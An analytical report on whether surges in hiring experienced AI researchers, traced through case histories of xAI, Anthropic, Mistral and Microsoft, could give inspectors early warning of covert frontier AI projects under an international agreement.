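# Hiring surges before fast entry into frontier AI, and whether they could help verify an international agreement

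## What does a newcomer need to build a frontier AI model, and what would inspectors look for?

A hiring surge is an unusually large number of experienced frontier AI staff joining one organisation within a few months. Frontier models are those at or near the highest general capability anyone has reached when they are released. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the best-known developers of such models, and this report calls them established laboratories because they had already trained some before the newcomers appeared. Since 2023 several newcomers, xAI first among them, have recruited heavily from these laboratories, bought very large numbers of chips, and within about two years released models close to the best available.

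Some researchers want governments to agree on limits to AI development, but a government that signed such an agreement might continue in secret. If its secret project needed the same scarce people that fast entrants have hired, their departure from known employers might reveal the project. How likely that is depends partly on what it takes to build a frontier model and partly on what inspectors could do with such a clue.

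### Chips, data, algorithms and people

All of today's frontier models are built with deep learning, in which a program adjusts the strengths of the connections in an artificial neural network until the network does well on an enormous number of examples. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) names three ingredients: data, the algorithms that turn data into a model, and compute, meaning the hardware that runs the calculations. It describes human capital as underlying all three, since people still do or direct the work that supplies them.

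Most of the money goes on compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025. That included about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training, $2.7 billion on compute to serve customers, and $2.9 billion on salaries and everything else. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's tally of who uses AI chips. A newcomer can enter for less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

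Analysts usually measure a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, which depends on the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. To compare clusters, they convert different chips into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would take two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations. By the same arithmetic, ten thousand H100s would take a little over a day, and could match the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 (about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations), in about five days. These settings are optimistic, so real runs would be slower. Still, the arithmetic shows why a serious project wants thousands of chips, which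 need a building, cooling and a large power supply.

### Where experience saves time

To train a model, staff first collect and filter data, remove duplicates and decide how much of each source to include. In pretraining, the model then learns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is an unrefined base model with broad knowledge. Post-training refines it, partly with hand-picked examples and partly with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes post-training as requiring only moderate compute but a lot of labour, although artificial training data is starting to reduce the labour.

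Most of the expense of building a frontier model goes into working out how to build it. Epoch AI points out that the training run that produces a named model comes at the end of a long search, in which companies test ideas at various scales and train models that they never release. A competitor that learned what works could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost.

Much of what that competitor would want to learn is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain from experience and never fully write down. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, "We can know more than we can tell." *Hivemind* (2026), a paper on how organisations share knowledge, lists typical examples of such knowledge: the reasons behind design decisions, awareness of past failures, a team's own conventions, and informal rules of thumb. In AI, knowledge of past failures may well be the most valuable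 of these. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites practitioners who report that many ideas do well in small experiments and then scale poorly. Each such failure takes a large experiment to discover, but someone who watched the idea fail at an established laboratory can rule it out without repeating the experiment.

People disagree about how much insiders' know-how is worth to a newcomer. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes some cases of quick imitation. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before it answers), several laboratories followed within months, some of them with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the structure of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information.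 Know-how evidently spreads fast, and hiring insiders is only one of the ways. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* argues that the companies probably don't have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind the closed ones despite less compute and worse data. This argument is reasonable for secrets but weaker for experience, since the teams behind the best open-weight models have by now trained several generations of large models themselves.

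Experienced people do not make up for missing chips either. Epoch AI doubts that copying could close a tenfold gap in compute. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with far less compute than the leaders, still spend much more of it on experiments than on final training runs, so whatever they have learned from others has not removed their need to experiment. Another shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that it narrows the gap several times over, but it requires a stronger model to copy, so it can help a newcomer catch up but cannot by itself push the frontier forward. A newcomer with few chips probably won't build a frontier model even with experienced staff, whereas a lack of experienced staff probably only delays a newcomer that has plenty of chips.

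### How many people have the skills

Estimates run from under 150 people to tens of millions, mostly because they count different groups. Scher and colleagues gathered most of these estimates, and Scher's later paper adds the overall figure. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development.

| Who counts | Estimate | Where the number comes from |
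|---|---|---|
| People fit to run a frontier training effort | Under 150, or perhaps hundreds | An executive's remark and common belief in the field |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | Credits for six models, scaled up |
| Researchers relevant to frontier development | Tens of thousands | Scher's overall judgement |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Estimated attendance |
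| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About a million | Company headcounts |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Users of a model-sharing site, students of an online course |

The 5,000 figure is a rough estimate. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 (470), Google's Gemini 1.5 (1,135), Meta's Llama 3 (559) and three Chinese models (544 between them), for a total of 2,708. They then nearly doubled it to account for Anthropic, xAI and others that do not publish enough detail to count. Credits are also an unreliable way to count staff, because companies choose whom to include, and the lists come from different years, so a person who changed employers could be counted twice.

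The low figure comes from David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who said in a 2025 interview that he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute" to develop a frontier model. This is one man's opinion about leadership, and is little help in estimating how many capable engineers those leaders would need. The tens of thousands in Scher's paper are also a judgement. He puts the number somewhere between the staff of the top companies and the whole software profession, and makes no separate count. His figure seems a sensible estimate of how many people could contribute to a project, but it would be a bad estimate of how many could lead one.

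A hiring surge would be easier to spot in a group of 150 people than in one of 5,000, because thirty recruits would make up 20% of the smaller group but only 0.6% of the larger one. Anyone watching for a surge would therefore care more about who is moving than about how many. Frequent moves among top researchers make this harder. *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (Axios, 2026) describes them moving between leading laboratories so often that frontier AI resembles a single connected ecosystem.

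All of these numbers also rely on the assumption that people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. These systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers.

### Declared laboratories and hidden ones

Verification is how parties to an agreement gain justified confidence that the others are keeping it. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) uses the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as its model. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear technology to military use. An AI agreement could borrow most of the IAEA's methods.

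Verification would probably start with declarations, in which each state lists its large data centres, its chips and the organisations that work on AI. Inspectors would then visit and compare what they find with the list. They might also have the right to make challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the host state must grant access within 24 hours, but the treaty's executive council has to agree by consensus first, and no state has to accept more than 20 such visits a year. Governments would also gather their own intelligence through satellites, intercepted communications and human sources. Treaties call the remote methods national technical means.

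Open-source intelligence is information from public material such as news, job advertisements, professional profiles and official filings. Most evidence about hiring belongs here. The IAEA already collects and analyses published scientific literature in this way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats open-source information as a less robust supplement to six other approaches, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own if fully developed. Three of the six use hardware and three use people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence).

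Baker and colleagues also distinguish between confirming that declared computing is what its owner claims and confirming that no undeclared computing exists. The two tasks require quite different evidence. At a declared laboratory, inspectors can count the chips, interview the staff, and check the records against the power consumption. They would have to find a hidden laboratory first, and if they found nothing, they could not tell whether one existed. Similarly, Harack and colleagues argue that a state can give a credible account of what a known team does but can hardly prove that no other team is doing forbidden work.

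Harack and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. Compute is finite, so the more of the world's chips inspectors can account for, the smaller any hidden project must be. Something similar could work for people if inspectors knew where most of the few hundred or few thousand key researchers worked. It would work less well, because a state can train new researchers without anyone noticing, whereas advanced chips come from a handful of factories. Harack and colleagues think monitoring the relevant people is probably infeasible.

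Chips are harder to detect in small numbers, though, which is the main reason to look at hiring. Scher and colleagues judge that data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Early research can need far fewer than 100. They cite an analysis of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for around half of them. A covert programme, in which a state secretly develops AI in breach of an agreement, could therefore assemble a team and begin work well before it owned anything detectable by satellite. During that period, the absence of the people it had recruited might be the only visible sign.

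### When a hiring surge would be a useful warning

Companies provide the only track record of fast entry so far. A fast entrant is an organisation that releases a competitive model within about 24 months of its first technical hires. A model is competitive if independent tests place it close to the best public models on the day it comes out. The lead time runs from the first sign of the project that outsiders could have noticed to the release of its first competitive model. That sign may appear months after the first recruit signs a contract. If a company took 24 months and its recruiting became visible in the sixth, the lead time was 18 months.

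Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, ask that verification give "early and reliable warning signs", where early means before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. This test is harder for a hiring surge to meet than the lead time suggests, because a company's lead time is measured to a public release, and a secret programme could use its model without releasing it. Inspectors would also need part of the lead time to confirm the suspicion and get governments to act.

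Hiring surges would be a reliable sign of a prohibited project only if they were common before such projects and rare otherwise. If a state can staff its programme with people it already employs, the absence of a surge offers little reassurance. AI companies also hire in bursts for ordinary reasons, such as a new product, new investment or the need to replace people who have just left. The likelihood ratio combines both conditions by dividing the probability of seeing a surge if a prohibited project exists by the probability of seeing one if it does not. A high ratio would make a surge worth investigating, but it would not by itself make a violation likely. That also depends on the base rate, which is the share of monitored organisations with prohibited projects. If that share is very small, most of the surges inspectors investigated would still come from innocent employers.

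## How did xAI build a competitive model within two years, and what could outsiders see at each step?

xAI released its first clearly competitive model, Grok 3, just under two years after the first press report that Elon Musk was recruiting for it. Outsiders could follow the company almost from the beginning. Musk is famous, journalists knew some of the people he approached, and he had little reason to hide what he was doing. A secret state programme would be much harder to follow, so the warning that hiring gave in this case is probably about as good as such a warning gets.

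### The first reports, February to April 2023

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and became one of its loudest critics. On 27 February 2023 The Information, a technology news site, reported that he had been approaching AI researchers in recent weeks about a new laboratory to build an alternative to ChatGPT. Its reporters had two sources with direct knowledge of the effort and a third who had heard about the conversations. They named Igor Babuschkin as Musk's choice to lead the work. Babuschkin, who had recently left DeepMind and specialised in the kind of model behind chatbots, gave them an interview. Other outlets reported the story within a day, including Reuters in *Elon Musk recruits team to develop OpenAI's ChatGPT rival* (2023).

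The first visible sign of xAI therefore appeared before the company existed. Musk incorporated it in Nevada ten days later, on 9 March. The filing listed Musk as sole director and Jared Birchall, who runs his family office, as secretary, and it authorised the sale of 100 million shares, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. IndustryWeek's *Elon Musk Forms X.AI Artificial Intelligence Company* (2023) reports that the press discovered the company on 14 April, five weeks later. Even then, the details reporters took from the filing could have described almost any business. ETCentric's *Elon Musk Announces New Artificial Intelligence Venture X.AI* (2023) noted that some analysts guessed Musk wanted the company for an "everything app" called X.

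The same day, the Financial Times reported, in a text that Today in the Markets reposted, that Musk had hired Babuschkin and roughly half a dozen other engineers and was recruiting from DeepMind and other top laboratories. He had also bought thousands of Nvidia processors and was asking investors in Tesla and SpaceX for money, according to the summary in Transport Topics' *Elon Musk Plans Startup to Rival OpenAI, Report Says*. ETCentric put the purchase at 10,000 chips. If all of them were for the new company, it had more than a thousand for each engineer, and it is hard to think of a use for so many other than training large models.

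News of the hiring came only 46 days before news of the chips, so watching recruitment would have given outsiders little extra warning. The gap would have been wider if Musk had needed to raise money before buying the chips.

In March, the month he incorporated xAI, Musk signed an open letter that called on developers to pause the training of powerful AI models for six months. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the rival start-up Inflection AI, later said he looked "a little bit askance" at someone who signed such a letter while speeding up his own effort. The letter was a misleading guide to Musk's plans, which The Information had reported accurately in February.

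### Eleven recruits and Musk

xAI introduced its team on a new website on 12 July 2023. Metz and McBride (2023), in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*, counted twelve men on it, including Musk. Later articles seem to disagree about the number of founders only because some of them leave him out. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, refers to twelve founding members, whereas The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) counts the eleven people he recruited.

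Most of the previous employers below come from Beltran (2023), in *xAI org chart*, who relied largely on the founders' LinkedIn profiles.

| Founder | Employer before xAI | Left xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Igor Babuschkin | DeepMind (earlier also OpenAI) | August 2025 |
| Manuel Kroiss | DeepMind and Google | March 2026 |
| Toby Pohlen | DeepMind | By mid-March 2026 |
| Guodong Zhang | DeepMind | March 2026 |
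| Christian Szegedy | Google | February 2025 |
| Yuhuai (Tony) Wu | Google | February 2026 |
| Zihang Dai | Google | March 2026 |
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI | Mid-2024 |
| Greg Yang | Microsoft | January 2026 |
| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto | February 2026 |
| Ross Nordeen | Tesla | March 2026 |

If Beltran is right about Zhang, eight of the eleven came directly from an established laboratory: seven from Google or DeepMind, which Google already owned, and one from OpenAI. Reporters disagreed about work histories and departure dates, even though these were some of the most closely watched careers in the industry. Metz and McBride described Zhang as a Toronto academic who had been an intern at DeepMind, while Beltran, four months later, listed him as a former DeepMind research scientist. Nolan and The Next Web reported that Szegedy left in February 2025, while The Information reported that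 he left in May.

Eleven recruits in about five months equal only 0.2% of the technical staff that Scher and colleagues estimate for the top companies. They would be about 7% of David Luan's much smaller group of trusted leaders if they all belonged to it, but some surely did not. The recruits were easy to notice because they were well known. Ba, for example, co-wrote the 2014 paper on Adam, a method for adjusting a neural network during training, and by 2023 other papers had cited it more than 95,000 times. His university and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre where he also worked, listed him as on leave.

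The website also invited experienced engineers and researchers to apply for jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area. By November, Beltran could add two people to the list: Xiao Sun, a former research scientist at Meta, and Fabio Aguilera-Convers, who had spent more than eleven years at Tesla, most recently managing data annotation for its driver-assistance system. Annotators, who label or grade the examples a model learns from, later became xAI's largest group of employees.

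### From Grok-1 to a factory in Memphis

xAI unveiled its first model, Grok-1, at the start of November 2023, less than four months after it had introduced the team. By the company's own tests it was somewhat better than GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and clearly worse than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March. Grok-1 was therefore an impressive piece of work for so new a company, but it was not a competitive model. In March 2024 xAI published its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that outsiders could examine the model for themselves.

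xAI's fundraising became visible next. In December 2023 the company notified the US securities regulator that it wanted to raise up to $1 billion and had already raised about $135 million. It then raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December, which brought the total to over $12 billion.

Some of the chips were harder to trace. In December 2023 Musk had Nvidia send X, formerly Twitter, 12,000 H100s reserved for Tesla. The public learned of this only in June 2024, when Nvidia's internal emails reached the press. An owner with several companies can evidently move a large amount of computing capacity between them without outsiders noticing for six months. xAI also rented chips. In July 2024 Musk wrote that xAI had trained its second model, Grok-2, on 24,000 H100s belonging to Oracle, a cloud provider. Anyone watching for a new xAI building would have missed that training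 run because it took place in another company's building.

xAI released Grok-2 on 14 August 2024. It performed much better than its predecessor and soon tied for second place on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

By then xAI had its own building. In June 2024 the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business association in Tennessee, announced that xAI would build a supercomputer in Memphis, which the company named Colossus. At the start of September Musk announced that 100,000 H100s were online and that the work had taken 122 days. If so, it had begun around the start of May, a month before the Chamber's announcement.

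SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the prospectus for its sale of shares, repeats the figure of 122 days and compares it with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre on an empty site. xAI saved time by moving into the shell of an existing factory. The expected peak demand of about 150 megawatts worried local officials, and while xAI was still negotiating with the city, it brought in 14 portable gas generators instead of waiting for grid power.

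Those generators became the easiest part of Colossus for outsiders to check. By May 2025, volunteers had flown over the site with thermal-imaging equipment and found at least 33 of them giving off heat. Environmental groups objected that xAI had no permits for the turbines, and the county health department granted a permit in July. At xAI's second site, Colossus II, reporters counted 59 gas turbines without federal air permits in July 2026. A developer willing to start later could have avoided this attention by waiting for an ordinary power connection.

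### Grok 3, Grok 4 and the lead time

xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025. An early version had already taken first place on Chatbot Arena. Votes of this kind measure which answers people prefer, and they are weaker evidence about difficult technical work, but they were independent of the company and they put Grok 3 level with or ahead of every public model. Grok 4 followed on 9 July 2025. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gave it 73 points on an index that combines several benchmarks, against 70 for the best models from OpenAI and Google. Whatever doubt remained after Grok 3 about whether xAI had caught up, Grok 4 removed it, at least for that summer.

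xAI said it had trained Grok 3 on Colossus with ten times the compute of earlier leading models. For Grok 4, the company used a cluster that it had doubled to 200,000 chips, and it devoted a far larger share of the work to reinforcement learning. Shortly before releasing Grok 4, it raised another $10 billion, half of it as debt.

The report in The Information came 721 days, or a little under 24 months, before the release of Grok 3. The other signs came later, some of them very late.

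| Sign | Became public | Who revealed it | Time before Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk approaches researchers | 27 February 2023 | The Information | Almost 24 months |
| Purchase of thousands of chips | 14 April 2023 | Financial Times | 22 months |
| Incorporation in Nevada (9 March) | 14 April 2023 | State filing | 22 months |
| Names of the founders | 12 July 2023 | xAI's website | 19 months |
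| Grok-1 | Early November 2023 | xAI | 15 months |
| Chips diverted from Tesla (December 2023) | June 2024 | Nvidia's internal emails | 8 months |
| Colossus | June 2024 | Greater Memphis Chamber | 8 months |
| Grok-2 | 14 August 2024 | xAI | 6 months |

Hiring gave about 15 months' more warning than the data centre did, which is the best argument for monitoring hiring that xAI's history offers. However, the first report of chips came so soon after the first report of hiring that the argument is weaker than the 15-month gap suggests.

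The figure of 24 months also depends on treating Grok 3 as the first competitive model. Counting Grok-2 instead, because it ranked second on Chatbot Arena, gives about 17 and a half months. Grok 3 is the safer choice, since Grok-2 was less convincing on other tests, but inspectors worried about a violation would be wise to plan for the shorter period. Musk also wrote in early January 2025 that pretraining of Grok 3 was complete, about six weeks before the public could try it.

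Either way, xAI qualifies as a fast entrant. Musk hired Babuschkin between late February and mid-April 2023, so xAI took between 22 and 24 months to go from its first technical hire to a competitive model. SpaceX claims in its prospectus that Grok reached the frontier in scientific reasoning "within two years of its initial model release", faster than other leading developers had reported. It bases this on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions. SpaceX counts from the release of Grok-1 in November 2023, which leaves out the eight months of recruiting and building before it. The claim also comes from the company itself, in a document meant to sell shares.

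### How many people worked there?

The public record covers xAI's first dozen people well but later hires poorly. The Financial Times counted about seven engineers in April 2023, and the company's website listed eleven founders besides Musk in July. By 2025 xAI had more than 1,200 employees, but this total doesn't show the size of the research team, because the largest division consisted of data annotators. The company laid off 500 annotators on 12 September 2025, equal to about two-fifths of that workforce total. A merger with X in March 2025 makes later totals even harder to interpret.

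Reporters had to count xAI's researchers one at a time. In August 2025 The Information searched LinkedIn and posts on X and found that xAI had hired at least 40 former Google employees since 2023. At least 19 of them were researchers and engineers who had joined that year. These are minimum figures, since LinkedIn shows only what people choose to post. A person with direct knowledge of the company said it had also hired aggressively from Meta, Amazon and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

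The dates of the hires matter more than the total. Grok 3 came out seven weeks into 2025, so most of the 19 researchers and engineers who joined that year probably arrived too late to contribute much to it. That leaves about 21 people from Google who joined earlier or did other kinds of work, and seven of those were founders. The recruitment that an outsider could most easily have counted was therefore partly a result of xAI's success. Someone who waited for dozens of moves on LinkedIn before raising the alarm might have done so after the competitive model was out.

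SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and, as Fortune (2026) reported, made its registration statement public on 20 May. Companies can face penalties for misleading investors in such filings, which gives outsiders some reason to trust them. However, the prospectus does not show how many of SpaceX's more than 22,000 full-time employees at the end of March worked on AI.

The prospectus gives more detail about computing hardware. Colossus and Colossus II together provide about one gigawatt of computing power, and the first cluster at the second site took 91 days to bring online. Capital spending on the AI business was $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The 2025 figure exceeds Epoch AI's estimate of everything Anthropic spent that year, although Anthropic rents much of its computing and so pays for it differently. The AI business, which includes X and its advertising,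 had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion.

Companies still choose some of what they disclose. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*, an earlier draft gave the construction cost of the first two Colossus II clusters as $2.7 million per megawatt, but SpaceX removed the figure before publication. All of these numbers appeared more than three years after the first reports of hiring, so they help reconstruct what xAI did but could not have served as an early warning.

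### The founders leave

Kosic returned to OpenAI in mid-2024, before Grok-2 was released. Szegedy and Babuschkin left in 2025, and Yang in January 2026. SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. Wu and Ba announced their exits a week later, within about a day of each other, and by mid-March only Kroiss and Nordeen remained with Musk. The Next Web reported on 28 March that both had gone, leaving Musk as the only one of the original twelve still there.

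Musk had already said on 13 March that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations up. He admitted that its coding tools could not compete with Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Only eight months earlier, Grok 4 had led an independent index.

SpaceX sought outside help from Cursor, whose programming software is popular with professional developers. In April the two companies made an agreement, and SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. It exercised that right in June and completed the purchase on 14 August. Meanwhile, xAI ceased to be a separate company. It became SpaceXAI in July and SpaceX Super Intelligence in October.

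xAI released Grok 4.7, the latest main version of Grok, on 21 September 2026. The company reached the frontier quickly, but as of December 2026 Grok is behind the strongest public models, which come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

### How much of the speed came from people?

Nobody can rerun xAI's first two years with different staff or fewer chips. Still, the order in which things happened is informative.

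Experience probably mattered most at the beginning. About a dozen people had a working large model within eight months of the first recruiting report. Most had helped build such systems at Google, DeepMind or OpenAI, and they presumably knew which approaches were not worth trying. Equally clever newcomers with the same chips would likely have needed longer, though it's hard to say how much longer. But DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have shown that teams can learn this work without a core of recruits from American laboratories.

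Between Grok-1 and Grok 3, the known core of the team hardly changed apart from Kosic's departure. Over the same period, xAI's computing hardware grew from a reported 10,000 chips in the spring of 2023 to 24,000 for Grok-2 and at least 100,000 for Grok 3. Grok's standing rose with each step, and Grok 3 appeared less than six months after Colossus came online. xAI was also hiring throughout, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute, but it suggests that compute was the main reason xAI closed the gap.

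xAI's speed in getting that compute also depended on skilled people other than AI researchers. Converting a factory in four months takes electrical engineers, construction managers and responsive suppliers. SpaceX attributes the pace partly to a culture that its businesses share under Musk, who has long lent engineers from one of his companies to another. Anyone who tracked only former employees of AI laboratories would have missed this recruitment, and xAI may have filled many of these roles without recruiting at all.

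A third source of speed was other companies' models. In April 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk said that xAI had "partly" used distillation from OpenAI's models to develop Grok, and he argued that AI companies generally distill one another's models. He did not say how much xAI had relied on it. Some of the progress that looks like the result of good hiring or large clusters must therefore have come from the work of researchers who stayed at OpenAI.

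The events of 2026 are the best evidence that chips alone are not enough. SpaceX had one of the largest training clusters in the world and more capacity than it chose to use for Grok. Anthropic, a direct competitor, agreed to rent some of it for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Yet Grok fell behind as the founders left. Its poor performance may well have led to the departures, rather than the other way around. Ba reportedly resigned amid tension over demands to improve the models, which implies that they were already disappointing. Nolan found the exact reasons for the departures unclear, and the merger with SpaceX had unsettled the company at the same time.

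The terms of the April agreement with Cursor are more direct evidence of what SpaceX thought it was missing. SpaceX would supply computing capacity, Cursor would supply data, code, documentation, "technical know-how" and some of its staff, and the two would work together on improving Grok. Customers and revenue were surely part of the reason for the $60 billion purchase that followed. But three years after Musk's first calls to researchers, the company had a gigawatt of computing power and was again trading resources for people with skills it lacked.

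## Which other organisations hired their way to a competitive model, and how long did it take?

Mistral and Meta arguably had competitive models within ten months of the first reports of their recruiting, less than half the time xAI needed. Anthropic took more than two years, and Microsoft may still not have a competitive model after 32 months.

Much of this spread comes from differences in what the organisations started with. Anthropic and Mistral, like xAI, were new companies that had to find money, chips and staff all at once. Microsoft, Meta and the big Chinese technology firms hired people into businesses that already had huge numbers of chips and thousands of engineers. Their times measure how long it takes to rebuild an existing effort, so averaging them with the new companies' times would be a mistake.

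### Anthropic and Mistral

In early 2021, Anthropic was a handful of people who had just quit OpenAI. The first public sign of the new company came on 29 December 2020, when OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving and that several colleagues planned to start a project with him. Accounts of the group's size range from seven to about fifteen, mainly because some cover only the co-founders and others include everyone who followed over the next few months.

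These people knew a great deal about training large models. Tom Brown was first author on the GPT-3 paper, which described OpenAI's largest language model at the time. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had led the work on scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model improves as its developers add data and compute.

Anthropic launched publicly in May 2021 with $124 million from investors and raised another $580 million in April 2022. It rented its chips from cloud providers, so there was no building like xAI's Memphis factory for outsiders to notice. It released its first public model, Claude, on 14 March 2023, 26 and a half months after OpenAI's announcement. By May, Claude was a close second to GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, 50 points behind. Under the Elo system the leaderboard then used, that gap means voters would prefer GPT-4's answer about 57% of the time.

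No other developer had a model level with GPT-4 either. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, for roughly a year, and Epoch AI finds that no later model has led for as long. If the standard is a model at the very top, Anthropic took 38 months, until it released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. That model reached first place on Chatbot Arena later that month. Even on the more generous count, Anthropic slightly exceeds the 24 months that define a fast entrant, though a difference of a month or two matters little.

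For an inspector, the date when a model first existed matters more than its release date. Anthropic has said that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. It therefore had a working model about 16 months after OpenAI's announcement, before ChatGPT was released. Anyone who had counted on 26 months of warning would have had about ten months less.

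Mistral was much faster, partly because a less powerful model was enough to attract attention. Arthur Mensch left DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix left Meta, to found the company in Paris in the spring of 2023. It became widely known on 13 June, when it raised €105 million about four weeks after starting work, before it had a product.

Mensch had co-written DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which showed in 2022 that developers were training their models on far too little data for their size. Lample and Lacroix had helped build LLaMA, Meta's first widely used language model with downloadable weights. Mistral's paper on its own first model, published in October 2023, had 18 authors, including four of the 14 people who had signed the LLaMA paper that February. Those four were a negligible share of the profession but more than a quarter of the LLaMA team, which had just built a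 leading open model. Someone comparing the two lists of authors could have noticed the move, but only after Mistral's first model was out.

That model, Mistral 7B, appeared on 27 September 2023. It was good for its size but far too small to compete with GPT-4. Mistral trained it on chips rented from the cloud company CoreWeave and on Leonardo, a publicly funded supercomputer in Italy. Mistral Large followed on 26 February 2024, eight and a half months after the news of the funding. Mensch told the Wall Street Journal that it had cost less than €20 million to train.

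Whether Mistral Large was competitive is debatable. In late March 2024 it was about level with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, and roughly 100 points behind Claude 3 Opus and the newest GPT-4, a gap at which voters would prefer the leading model nearly two times out of three. It was among the best models from any company outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it seems reasonable to count it as competitive, with reservations.

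Mistral has since fallen well behind. Raschka gives a score of 26 for its recent Mistral Large 4 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which Grok 4 once led. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the same version of the index in October, the top model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. Mistral has always had far fewer chips than the leaders, which probably explains much of the gap. It has also put a lot of effort into small models and business customers, so the score may understate what its researchers could do with a larger budget.

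### Microsoft and Meta

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, would run a new division called Microsoft AI. Karén Simonyan, another former DeepMind researcher, joined him, as did most of the roughly 70 employees of Inflection AI, the start-up that the two had founded with Reid Hoffman. Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, largely to license its models. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft had also hired about 24 people from Google DeepMind in six months.

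Few companies had better access to chips than Microsoft. Omdia, a market research firm, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's leading AI chips in 2024, about twice as many as Meta. Most of them went to Microsoft's cloud customers, including OpenAI. Microsoft AI, the new division, used about 15,000 H100s to train MAI-1-preview, its first large language model trained from scratch, according to its *Two in-house models in support of our mission*. That is about 3% of Omdia's estimate of Microsoft's 2024 purchases.

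Çelebi (2025) reported in *Microsoft trained MAI-1 on 15,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs* that MAI-1-preview ranked thirteenth on LMArena (the new name of Chatbot Arena) when it appeared in August 2025. That was 17 months after the Inflection deal. xAI had taken about as long to tie for second place on the same leaderboard.

Microsoft took longer than xAI partly because, until October 2025, its agreement with OpenAI limited how large a model it could train for itself. It also had less reason to hurry, because it could put OpenAI's models into its own products. Microsoft is therefore a poor test of whether experienced recruits can produce a competitive model quickly. Its example does show that dozens of experienced recruits may not produce one for well over a year if their employer has other plans for its chips.

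Microsoft has been more ambitious in 2026. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, describes a long-term mission of self-sufficiency under Ali Farhadi, who leads the company's Superintelligence team. Farhadi previously ran the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, and other researchers from the institute have joined him. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* presents a reasoning model that the team trained without distilling other companies' models. Microsoft's staff therefore could not simply have copied the model's abilities from OpenAI, which matters for judging the value of the hires.

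In October, Microsoft finished pretraining a much larger model, MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion at a time. Suleyman told employees that it beat the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a quarter of the training compute, according to a Business Insider story relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类* (2026). His claim relied on private tests, MAI-Base-2 was not yet a finished product, and OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6 by then.

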